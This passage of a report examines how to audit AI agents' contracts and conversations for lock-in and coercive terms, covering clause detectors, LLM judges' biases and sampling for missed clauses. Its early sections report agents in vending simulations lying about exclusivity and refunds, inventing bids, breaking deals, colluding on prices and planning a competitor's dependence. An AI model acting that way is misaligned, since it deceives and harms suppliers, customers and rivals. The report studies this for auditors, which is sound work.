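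Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 was "lying to suppliers about exclusivity, and lying to customers about refunds". According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the agent got a 40% discount after telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also bought from competitors. The site also reports that, at the end of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

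In this example, the buyer falsely promised exclusivity and did not restrict anyone else. A detector for exclusivity terms might find the sentence, but it is harmful because it is false, and only the order records show that.

Claude Fable 5, a later model, came closer to imposing lock-in. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the agent planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In its reasoning, the agent wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." It also falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price.

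In a more recent vending test, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Other companies' models also broke agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

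Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in some price-fixing, but that the company found none of the deceptive or power-seeking tactics of earlier models. Opus 4.8 also made less money. If that pattern is general, a business that picks its agent by profit alone may end up with one that uses these tactics.

The set-up encourages ruthless behaviour, since the agents' goal is to maximise their money. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, adds that the Arena prompt includes a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. But nobody asked for false exclusivity claims or a dependent competitor; the agents chose those methods themselves. A gym manager who writes "Keep cancellations as low as possible" gives an agent a similar but milder goal.

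These were all simulations, so no real supplier or customer lost money. But the gap between simulation and practice is not large. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that the company had installed in offices, with AI agents making all the business decisions.

### Requested, copied or chosen

The effect of a harmful request is the easiest to measure, because researchers can change only the instructions. In a third version of their test, Wang and colleagues told the 20 agents to get money from others by methods such as listing items they did not own. The table shows how many of the sellers' agreed deals went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

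| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Overall, the harmful instructions more than doubled the share of bad deals, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 followed them far more than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.4-mini's small increase is less reassuring than it looks, because it tried to list items it did not own 22 times under each set of instructions.

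The evidence that models copy harmful text from existing text is indirect. Models often wrote one-sided clauses and deceptive web pages without being asked to, and much of the wording resembles what companies already use. No study here traced a harmful term to its source or compared the models' drafts with human drafts for the same job. Copying is still the most likely explanation for most of the harmful text in ordinary drafting, since those prompts gave the models little reason to invent new ways of exploiting anyone.

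Evidence that agents choose harmful tactics is more direct but comes from fewer cases. Vending-Bench records show agents reasoning about profit and then deceiving someone to get it. They don't show how often an agent with an everyday business goal would do the same, and the differences between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that the rate varies by model.

There is even less evidence of lock-in, mainly cancellation forms that discourage or prevent leaving and Fable 5's plan to make a competitor dependent. None of these studies counted threats or how often agents write renewal deadlines, exit fees or exclusivity demands into contracts. Auditors have good reason to look for such terms, but there is no published base rate for them.

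## Which assumptions of clause detection hold for AI agents

The studies of what agents write did not run clause detectors on that text. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared an unfair-terms detector's flags on agents' contracts or conversations with lawyers' labels.

A few projects do related work, but none of them measures how well a detector finds unfair terms. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* uses models to score the drafting of model-written clauses. *Better Call CLAUSE* tests whether models detect planted contradictions. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) compares 20 model-written smart contracts (agreements written as computer code) with legal requirements.

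### The closest thing to a direct test

Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, worked with Con Edison, a New York utility, on a system that flags problematic revisions to contract clauses and rewrites them. They had 430 real revisions, 287 labeled acceptable and 143 unacceptable. They inferred most of the labels from 20 negotiated contracts, counting a clause as unacceptable if the negotiators edited it and as acceptable if it differed from the template but nobody edited it.

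The real revisions were too few for training, so the researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write more of both kinds and kept about 27,000. They trained a classifier on the generated revisions and tested it on the real ones. They also prompted Llama to judge the real revisions directly.

| Detector | Accuracy, model-written revisions | Accuracy, real revisions | Unacceptable ones caught (of 143) | Acceptable ones flagged (of 287) |
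|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 85.9% | 84.7% | about 100 | about 23 |
| Prompted Llama | Not tested | 65.7% | about 124 | about 129 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.)

Accuracy fell by only about one point between model-written and real revisions, which suggests that a classifier can transfer from one to the other. But an auditor needs transfer in the opposite direction, from human contracts to agents' text. The test was also not fully independent, because Topollai and colleagues had used the real revisions to filter the model-written ones. And "acceptable" meant that negotiators let a clause stand, so a clause with that label could still be unfair.

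The classifier had trouble with changes to numbers, such as a bigger budget or a later deadline. That is a serious weakness for detecting lock-in, because changing 30 days to 90 can cost a gym member hundreds.

### Six assumptions and six invented outputs

Without a direct test, an auditor has to work out which of the detectors' assumptions still hold. The table lists six assumptions, each with an invented output from the gym's agent that challenges it. The predictions are based on reasoning and have not been tested. They assume the detectors are a keyword rule for automatic renewal and exclusivity, a classifier trained on CLAUDETTE, and a prompted model given definitions of lock-in and coercion.

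| Assumption | Agent's output | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is a standard form | "Stay until May and I'll freeze your fees all summer." | No flag | No flag; few training sentences look like this | Probably no flag; it reads as a friendly offer |
| One side writes the terms | "The gym buys machines exclusively from the supplier for three years, at 15% off." | Flag for "exclusively" | No flag; it has no such category | Flag, perhaps ignoring the discount |
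| One sentence is enough | "Have you thought about the progress you'd lose?" (fifth such message to a member who is leaving) | No flag | No flag | No flag on this message, but probably one on the whole chat |
| The wording resembles the training contracts | "Nothing to do! We'll hold your place for another year unless you tell us by 1 October." | No flag | Probably no flag | Probably a flag |
| The drafter does not adapt to the detector | "Membership carries on until our yearly review." (kept because it scored better than other drafts) | No flag | No flag if its score picked the draft | Possibly a flag for the missing exit right |
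| The judge is independent of the drafter | "Membership renews automatically each year unless cancelled 90 days before expiry." | Flag, whoever wrote it | No flag, whoever wrote it; it has no renewal category | Flag, but perhaps less often if the same model family wrote it |

### Standard forms and chat promises

Lippi and colleagues built CLAUDETTE for contracts that a business drafts alone and requires consumers to accept. A membership agreement that a gym's AI agent writes once and uses for every new member fits that description. An agreement that the agent generates separately for each member probably fits it too. Under Directive 93/13, a clause can count as drafted in advance even if the agent wrote it seconds before showing it to the member, as long as she had no chance to influence it.

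Under article 3, as reprinted in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), negotiating one term does not exempt the others from challenge if the contract is still standard overall. For example, if a member persuades the agent to drop the joining fee, the renewal clause can still be challenged.

The assumption fails for the promise to freeze fees. The agent made it to one member, in answer to her question, and the main risk is that the gym won't honour it. She may not realise that she has agreed to something. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer organisation DECO, warns that people who deal with chatbots are often unaware that they have formed a contract, and that default settings may have misled them. Clause detection assumes that a contract exists, so it can't catch this problem.

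### When two agents bargain

Suppose a member also has an agent, and it negotiates with the gym's. The Directive exempts individually negotiated terms, so the auditor has to decide whether the two agents negotiated. Nobody seems to have settled this, but the Directive's wording suggests how three cases might come out:

- The gym's agent proposes the 90-day renewal clause and the member's agent accepts it at once. Nobody influenced the clause, so the fairness test should still apply.
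- The member's agent asks for 30 days, but the gym's agent has orders never to change the deadline. The request had no chance of success, so the test should apply here too.
- The member's agent gets the deadline cut to 30 days in return for a higher price. This looks like negotiation, provided the law treats the agent's bargaining as the member's own.

The gym would have to prove that the agents negotiated the clause, and the log of their messages would be the obvious evidence.

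The condition in the third case is uncertain. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls on policymakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. The member's agent may also not serve her interests, for example if the gym supplied it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* includes principles on conflicts of interest and on protecting such agents from manipulation. According to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the institute has since started drafting standard terms for contracts made through agents, a project that runs until March 2027. The law firm Freshfields reports suggestions for extending the Directive's annex to terms that force automated contracting on consumers or restrict their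 choice of agent.

Prompted models are unreliable at judging whether a term was negotiated. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares how two models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, turned article 3 into formal rules. GLM's rules treated a term as not negotiated if either the rule about advance drafting or the one about the burden of proof applied, while Kimi's required both. A clause that met only one of these conditions could therefore be subject to the fairness test under GLM's rules but not under Kimi's.

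Even real negotiation doesn't guarantee fair terms. For *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023) asked 15 engineers, managers and other staff who carry out commercial contracts what they considered unfair. Eleven described one-sided rights or duties, such as a buyer's power to change its policies at any time and bind the supplier to them. Nine described vague language. The three lawyers who reviewed the findings agreed about imbalance but not vagueness, which they said drafters use deliberately to keep contracts flexible.

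Singhal and colleagues then labelled commercial contracts themselves, using "clearly unfair" for a direct imbalance and "potentially unfair" for risky ambiguity. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 84% accuracy, nine percentage points more than a prompted Vicuna-13B. So a detector can work on negotiated contracts, but it needs labels made for them. The "potentially unfair" grade in CLAUDETTE has a different meaning.

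Consumer law offers no test for the gym's supply deal. A detector can still report that the deal is exclusive for three years, and a person can then compare that exclusivity with the discount.

### Pressure that no single sentence contains

Many harmful terms fit in one sentence. "If you cancel today, you lose your ten prepaid classes" is a threat that a detector could find in a chat as easily as in a contract. A question about lost progress is harder to detect, because asking it once is harmless but asking it a fifth time wears the user down.

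Making the detector more sensitive to single messages is a bad solution. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations of *n* messages with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector checks each message separately and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a harmless 20-message conversation has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. At a 1% false alarm rate, the chance is 18%. Real errors would probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but an auditor would still read many harmless conversations. Giving a prompted model the whole conversation makes more sense, though nobody appears to have measured how well this works for detecting coercion.

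An agent can sometimes lock customers in without writing a sentence that a detector could flag. The gym's agent might preselect the annual plan on the sign-up page, or export a member's training records in a format that only the gym's app can open. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* warns that agents can narrow people's choices through defaults, closed pathways and dependence on one interface. Similarly, Lagioia and colleagues note that online platforms' ranking systems can cut consumers off from discounts or other sellers while appearing consistent with the terms of service.

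*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) explains that European law covers unfair terms in one directive and unfair practices, meaning misleading or aggressive ones, in another. CLAUDETTE's labels come from the law on unfair terms. A detector trained on them could find nothing wrong with any document the gym's agent writes, even while the agent breaks the law on unfair practices.

An agent can also ignore a fair contract. Agents in Sajja and Zimmermann's catering simulation often did, and reading their agreements would not have revealed it.

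### From human text to machine text

Agents' boilerplate probably resembles the contracts used to train clause detectors, since language models learned to write contracts from similar documents. The breezy renewal message in the table is less like those contracts. No study has measured this shift in wording for unfair terms, but there is a good comparison from another field.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on human posts and on 7,838 hand-labelled texts from six language models. The table gives the F1 of three detectors, averaged over hateful and harmless texts.

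| Detector | Human posts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.632 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.824 |

All eight detectors did better on GPT-3.5's text than on the human posts, so machine text is not always harder. But all eight did worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's, several of them much worse. (The human posts came from a different dataset with its own labels, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than the one with people.)

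Much of the drop came from false alarms. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective's false alarm rate rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. Clause detectors could make the same kind of error on contracts. If a new model often reassures customers that they may leave "at any time" or "at your sole discretion", a detector that associates those phrases with unfair clauses will flag the sentences most favorable to customers. An auditor who measured the false alarm rate on last year's model would not expect these errors.

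A detector's errors may also be less varied on machine-written text. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that machine-written texts lie closer together than human ones when a program converts them into numbers. The average distance was 0.30 for machine texts and 0.47 for human ones. These texts were not contracts, but if an agent phrases its renewal clause in nearly the same way every time, a detector will tend to catch all of the copies or none. A detector with 80% recall across many companies' contracts could then have 100% or 0% recall on one agent's contracts.

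### Drafts chosen by their score

The companies whose contracts are in CLAUDETTE wrote them before the classifier existed, so they had no reason to take it into account. But an AI agent's developer might use a detector's score to improve the agent, which would make the score a less reliable measure of lock-in and coercive terms in the agent's text.

The detector from the first worked example has 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the gym's agent writes 1,000 drafts, each with one clause to check, and 100 of those clauses are unfair. The gym discards every draft that the detector flags. That removes 80 unfair drafts and 45 fair ones, leaving 875, of which 20 are unfair. The share of unfair drafts falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the detector flags none of the remaining drafts, so its recall on them is zero.

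Training an agent on the detector's score can have a stronger effect than filtering, because it rewards the agent for writing more of whatever the detector passes. Some of that text will be fairer, and some will be unfair in ways the detector misses. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A manager who keeps switching to the agent with the fewest flags creates a weaker version of the same pressure.

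When a model is trained on a classifier's score, it is hard to tell afterwards whether its drafting has improved. Topollai and colleagues trained a model to rewrite unacceptable clauses, using their classifier's score as the reward, then measured success with the same classifier. The share of rewrites classed as acceptable rose from 67.5% to 81.9%. The paper acknowledges that the classifier is imperfect and calls the measure a practical proxy. Nobody labelled the rewrites independently, so the 14-point gain could come from better drafting, a closer fit to the classifier's quirks, or both.

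If the agent's developer has never used the detector or anything trained on the same labels, this assumption is fairly safe.

### Judges from the drafter's family

When one language model drafts a contract and another checks it, both may come from the same company and have been trained on much of the same text. No study has tested whether this makes the checker miss unfair clauses, but several have tested how models judge other work by similar models.

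Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. A judge might favour its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same answers. For example, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiar wording seems to explain much of this effect, which shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge.

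Clause detection is closer to the yes-or-no questions that Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied. They looked at cases where a text had failed a requirement and calculated

bias ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own texts / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' texts

On code, where tests determine the right answer, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it made so few mistakes that this overstates the practical effect. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were too close to 1 to be sure of any bias. On medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, while the two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than others'.

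In the medical test, the bias was stronger for negative criteria, which describe faults. This is particularly relevant to auditors because nearly all the criteria used in clause detection are negative, such as "Does this clause lock the customer in?"

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that couldn't answer a question may not recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. They therefore compared how often each judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to favour itself 33.5% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more often. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they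 repeated. Some bias remained, including about half of the self-preference measured for Gemma 2 9B on a test of general helpfulness.

This is a strong objection to the idea that models recognise and protect their own work. Auditors still have a problem, though, because a judge that is uncertain about renewal deadlines will miss bad deadlines from every drafter, and switching to a judge from another model family may not help.

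Judges' bias toward models from their own family also differs between families. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small bias in Llama. Family is also only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models whose answers resemble the judge's own.

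Shared mistakes may matter more than favouritism. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. This makes weaker models look better than they are, especially those from the judge's own provider. For example, if the drafter and the judge both wrongly treat 90 days' notice as normal for a gym contract, the drafter would include that term and the judge would pass it.

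A checker from another model family helps with some errors. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a second Qwen model to check a Qwen judge raised the judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with a misleading appeal to authority. GPT-4o worked better as the checker for three of the four biases tested. But a model from another company may have learned from many of the same gym contracts, so it could also fail to flag the 90-day deadline.

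## Running an audit of an agent's drafts and commitments

No detector is reliable enough to check an agent's text on its own, so an audit runs several in sequence and then measures what they missed. The closest published guidance comes from e-discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which lawyers use software to find relevant documents among thousands or millions. E-discovery resembles an audit because the text being sought is often rare and a program decides which text nobody will read. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test such a search and defend the result in court. *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (The Future Society & IEEE, 2023) has practical chapters on checking the steps that exclude documents and on choosing sample sizes.

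### Write the plan, then collect everything

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing a plan before the review starts. It should state the targets for recall and precision, the acceptable uncertainty, who will check the samples and what result will trigger more work. For an agent, the plan should also list the kinds of output covered and the limits for lock-in, such as a notice window of 30 days. An auditor who chooses the limits after seeing the results can make almost any agent pass, so a limit that changed midway is a warning sign.

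Exporting the agent's logs directly is safer than accepting the files the company hands over, because the company may not think of a chat as a contract and may leave it out. The collection should include drafts, negotiations, whole conversations, sign-up and cancellation pages, and default settings such as a preselected annual plan. Gaps tend to show up in other records, so it helps to check a random sample of members' bills. If a bill contains a charge that no collected text explains, something is missing from the collection.

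### Turn the text into a table of commitments

The auditor then lists each commitment in a table, recording who may or must do what, when, and at what cost. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, uses a prompt that asks a language model for part of this: the person who has the duty, the modal verb (such as "shall" or "may"), and a summary of the action. The prompt also covers duties worded without a modal verb, as in "Your membership continues for another year unless you tell us." The auditor needs to add columns for the deadline and the cost.

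Some columns are harder to fill than others. For *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a system that extracts duties from regulations, annotators agreed most on the type of duty (kappa 0.89) and least on what a cross-reference pointed to (0.78). An agent creates the same problem when it offers a member "the same deal as last year". Other sentences don't say who has the duty. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gives the example "Taxes must be paid". If the gym's agent writes "All fees must be settled before departure", a person should decide who owes what.

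The most damaging extraction errors change a number or drop a condition. *LegalHalluLens* (2026), which audits the mistakes models make with legal text, lists questions for catching them. Does the contract state this exact value, or is it just a common one? Is the notice period in the right unit, since 30 days is not the same as one month? Did the extraction leave out an "unless"? A program can catch some of these errors by rejecting any row with a figure that doesn't appear in the source passage, except for costs the auditor calculated.

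The table also makes a missing exit right easier to spot, though the auditor should confirm it in the contract itself.

### One case, stage by stage

Suppose the gym's agent sells a 12-month membership at 40 a month. The contract draft contains passage A, and the chat with one member contains B, C and D. That member has already paid 120 for ten classes and receives C after objecting to a price rise.

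| Passage | Who may or must do what | When | Cost to the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The membership shall automatically renew for a further year unless the member gives notice at least 90 days before it ends." | Member must pay for a second year | If she misses the deadline | 480 |
| B. "If you stop early, the rest of the year just comes out in one go." | Member must pay all remaining fees | On leaving early | 360 after month 3 |
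| C. "Say yes to the new price today and the ten classes you've paid for stay yours." | Gym may take back the classes (implied) | If she refuses today | 120 |
| D. "You can freeze your membership at any time." | Member may pause | Whenever she likes | None |

A is a plain lock-in clause, B is an exit fee in friendly words, C is a pressure message and D is harmless. The auditor applies the renewal rule and a rule that flags the words "fee" and "penalty", then a classifier trained on CLAUDETTE. A prompted model with definitions of lock-in and coercion checks everything the rules or the classifier flag, plus a random tenth of the rest. The results for the classifier and the prompted model are predictions.

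| Passage | Keyword rules | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flag | No flag; it has no renewal category | Flag |
| B | No flag | Probably no flag | Flag, but only if B is in the random tenth |
| C | No flag | Probably no flag | Flag, but only if C is in the random tenth and the model can read her objection |
| D | No flag | Probably a false alarm, because of "at any time" | Cleared |

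The lawyer will certainly receive A, but there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that neither B nor C reaches the prompted model. Sending the model more random text would help, but an easier fix is to flag every row in the table of commitments where leaving or refusing costs the customer money. This rule catches A, B and C, whatever their wording, but only if the extraction was right, so the random share is still needed. The model should also get the whole conversation with each chat message, or C will look like a generous offer.

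The lawyer can then ask questions that the programs can't answer. For A, is 90 days unreasonably early? For B, does the contract itself require the remaining fees, and did the member know this before she signed? For C, does any term let the gym take back classes she has paid for? If not, the threat has no basis in the contract, but she may still give in to it.

### Record how bad each term is

The auditor should also record how severe each passage is, because a count of three flags gives them all equal weight. The five-level scale and worst-score rule from *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* would work here. The auditor can add the exit cost and the number of people affected. If 200 members sign the draft, clause A could cost them up to 96,000 in total, while message C threatens one person with a loss of 120.

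Sorting flags by money means the lawyer reads A before C, but a threat to one member may need an answer the same day. If nearly every flag gets the same severity level, the scale is too vague or the reviewers are not using it.

### The daily load

Now suppose a chain of gyms uses agents that write 1,000 clauses a day, 2% of them unfair. That gives 20 unfair clauses and 980 fair ones. The first stage is a classifier with a recall of 0.89 and a false alarm rate of 0.108, the rates calculated earlier for BERT from *Text to Trust*. Each day it flags:

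- 0.89 × 20 ≈ 18 unfair clauses
- 0.108 × 980 ≈ 106 fair clauses

By the precision formula, about 14% of the flags are correct, so the lawyer reads about six false alarms for every correct flag. At two minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about four hours a day. About 2 of the 876 unflagged clauses, or 0.25%, are unfair.

These figures are optimistic for lock-in, because the classifier's training labels, from CLAUDETTE, barely cover it.

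A second model can reduce the lawyer's work by checking the classifier's flags first. In *Text to Trust*, o3-mini had a recall of about 0.913 and wrongly flagged about 15% of fair clauses. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it keeps 0.913 × 17.8 ≈ 16 of the unfair clauses flagged each day and 0.15 × 106 ≈ 16 of the fair ones. The lawyer then reads 32 flags in about an hour, and half of them are correct. However, the number of missed unfair clauses rises from 2.2 to 3.8 a day.

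Alternatively, o3-mini could read all 1,000 clauses, and the lawyer could read any clause that either program flags. The table compares the two designs when the programs' errors are independent and when they overlap as much as possible. With maximum overlap, the classifier also misses every clause that o3-mini misses, and o3-mini repeats all the classifier's false alarms.

| Second stage | Overlap of errors | Unfair clauses sent to lawyer | Fair clauses sent to lawyer | Precision | Unfair clauses missed |
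|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 17.8 | 105.8 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Checks flags only | None | 16.2 | 15.9 | 51% | 3.8 |
| Checks flags only | Complete | 17.8 | 105.8 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Reads everything | None | 19.8 | 237.1 | 8% | 0.2 |
| Reads everything | Complete | 18.3 | 147.2 | 11% | 1.7 |

When the second stage checks only the first stage's flags, shared misses do no extra harm, because the second stage never sees the clauses the first one missed. Shared false alarms are the problem, because the second stage doesn't remove them and the lawyer gets the same 124 flags. When the second stage reads everything, shared misses matter a great deal. It should cut misses from 2.2 a day to 0.2, but it cuts them only to 1.7 if the first stage also missed every clause that the second stage misses.

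Having o3-mini check a random sample of a tenth of the unflagged text would catch few missed clauses, for the same reason. The sample contains about 0.22 unfair clauses a day, so o3-mini would find one every five days if its errors were independent, and one every 22 days if they overlapped completely. It would also add about 13 false alarms a day. A lawyer should therefore read some of the sample directly.

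### How often detectors make the same mistakes

Language models make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

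Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ* between their errors,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. If misses in the two stages of the gym audit had the same correlation, about 0.9 unfair clauses a day would get past both stages, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent and 1.7 if they overlapped completely.

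Choosing different models gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, errors were more correlated between more accurate models, so upgrading both stages could increase the overlap.

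A trained classifier and a prompted model may share fewer errors than two prompted models, but there seems to be no published measurement of this for contract clauses. An auditor can measure the overlap by running both on the same labelled clauses and counting how many unfair ones both miss.

### Sampling the text that nobody flagged

An auditor who reads only the flagged clauses can't tell how much the detectors missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two collections with identical flagged clauses. Every unflagged clause is fair in one collection and unfair in the other, but the auditor sees the same flags in both. The auditor therefore has to sample the unflagged text.

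If the auditor reads *n* random unflagged clauses and finds no unfair ones, the largest miss share still plausible at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ahmadia and colleagues give the Rule of Three as a shortcut, which means dividing 3 by the sample size. For 300 clauses, the result is about 1%.

At the 1% limit, almost 9 of the 876 clauses would be unfair clauses that the classifier misses each day. It catches 18, so its recall could be as low as 67%. The true figures in this example are 0.25% and 89%, but a sample of 300 with no unfair clauses is too small to confirm either.

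Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example with 500,000 documents, about 2% of them relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 of the documents that the program rejected and find that only 10, or 0.67%, are relevant, yet the program's estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading a 3% miss share as 97% recall, because the miss share is measured against the rejected documents and recall against all the relevant ones.

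To put the miss share below 0.25% with no misses, the auditor needs

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.0025) ≈ 1,197 clauses

But if the true share is 0.25%, a sample of that size will contain three unfair clauses on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. It is more practical to aim for a limit of 0.5% and allow some misses.

| Clauses sampled | Misses allowed | Miss share ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.25% |
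|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1% or more | 47% |
| 598 | 0 | 0.5% or more | 22% |
| 1,197 | 0 | 0.25% or more | 5% |
| 3,900 | 12 | 0.5% or more | about 81% |

The classifier leaves about 26,000 clauses unflagged in a month, so the largest sample would be about 15% of them. At €29 a clause, as in the German corpus, that sample would cost about €113,000, compared with about €8,700 for 300 clauses. An auditor who can't afford the largest sample should report the 1% limit.

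Relying on a tiny sample is a common mistake. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that such a sample may contain no missed items and so give a false impression of perfect recall. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, a person checked 75 passages from platforms' terms, only 15 of which the model had left unlabelled. None of the 15 was a miss, so the measured recall was 100%, but up to 18% of all the unlabelled passages could still have been misses. The paper itself says that 15 passages are too few to infer much about recall.

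A large sample can also mislead if the auditor reports the wrong figure. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in e-discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate a miss share to within 2 percentage points. That margin is eight times the miss share in the gym example. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting such margins makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are. The auditor should instead report the number of misses found and the interval calculated from it.

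### Getting more from the sample

The share of unfair clauses varies across the unread text. When o3-mini filters the classifier's flags, it discards about 92 clauses a day. If the two programs' errors are independent, about 1.7% of these are unfair, almost seven times the share among clauses the classifier never flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to sample such groups at different rates and combine the limits. The auditor can sample the discarded flags more heavily, but must still sample the rest, because a classifier with no category for renewal clauses may give them very low scores.

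The people who read the sample also make mistakes. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If a lawyer recognises only 80% of unfair clauses, the 1% limit becomes 1% / 0.8, or 1.25%. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding the program's decision from reviewers at first. In a second pass, the reviewers look at the disagreements and may change their decisions, and the auditor logs every change.

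Another mistake is to test a revised detector on the same sample used to revise it. If the auditor finds message C in the sample and writes a rule for it, the rule will catch C, but that is little evidence that it will catch the next threat. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample for the revised detector. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, a new test may also be necessary when the detector's prompt or model changes, or when the text changes. An update to the gym's agent counts as a change in the text, because it could reword the renewal clause in every new contract.

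### What the audit report should disclose

An audit report should disclose at least the following so that readers can judge whether its results apply to other text and how much the detectors may have missed.

An auditor can estimate the base rate of unfair clauses by having a lawyer read a random sample. If the lawyer finds 20 unfair clauses in 1,000, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Across that interval, the classifier's precision could be anywhere from 9% to 21%.

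The audit records who labelled the clauses, under which country's law and on what date, how often the reviewers disagreed, and whether the labels cover lock-in at all.

The audit report should give the results from both halves of the paired rewording test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe a way to put an upper limit on the failure rate. The auditor picks a paraphrasing program in advance, rewords a random set of unfair clauses several times each, and counts the clauses with at least one version that escapes the detector. If none of 59 clauses has such a version, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of rewording that the program produces. The 59 clauses must come from randomly sampled text, because clauses that the detector has already flagged are easier for it to catch. If 2% of clauses are unfair, finding 59 means labelling about 3,000.

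**The outputs not covered.** Examples are phone calls, default settings, languages nobody checked and conversations the company had deleted.

Ahmadia and colleagues would add the sampling method, the raw counts, the reviewers' qualifications and any repairs made after a failed test. A report on an agent should also give the version tested and say whether the agent's developer used the detector's scores to train it or choose its drafts.

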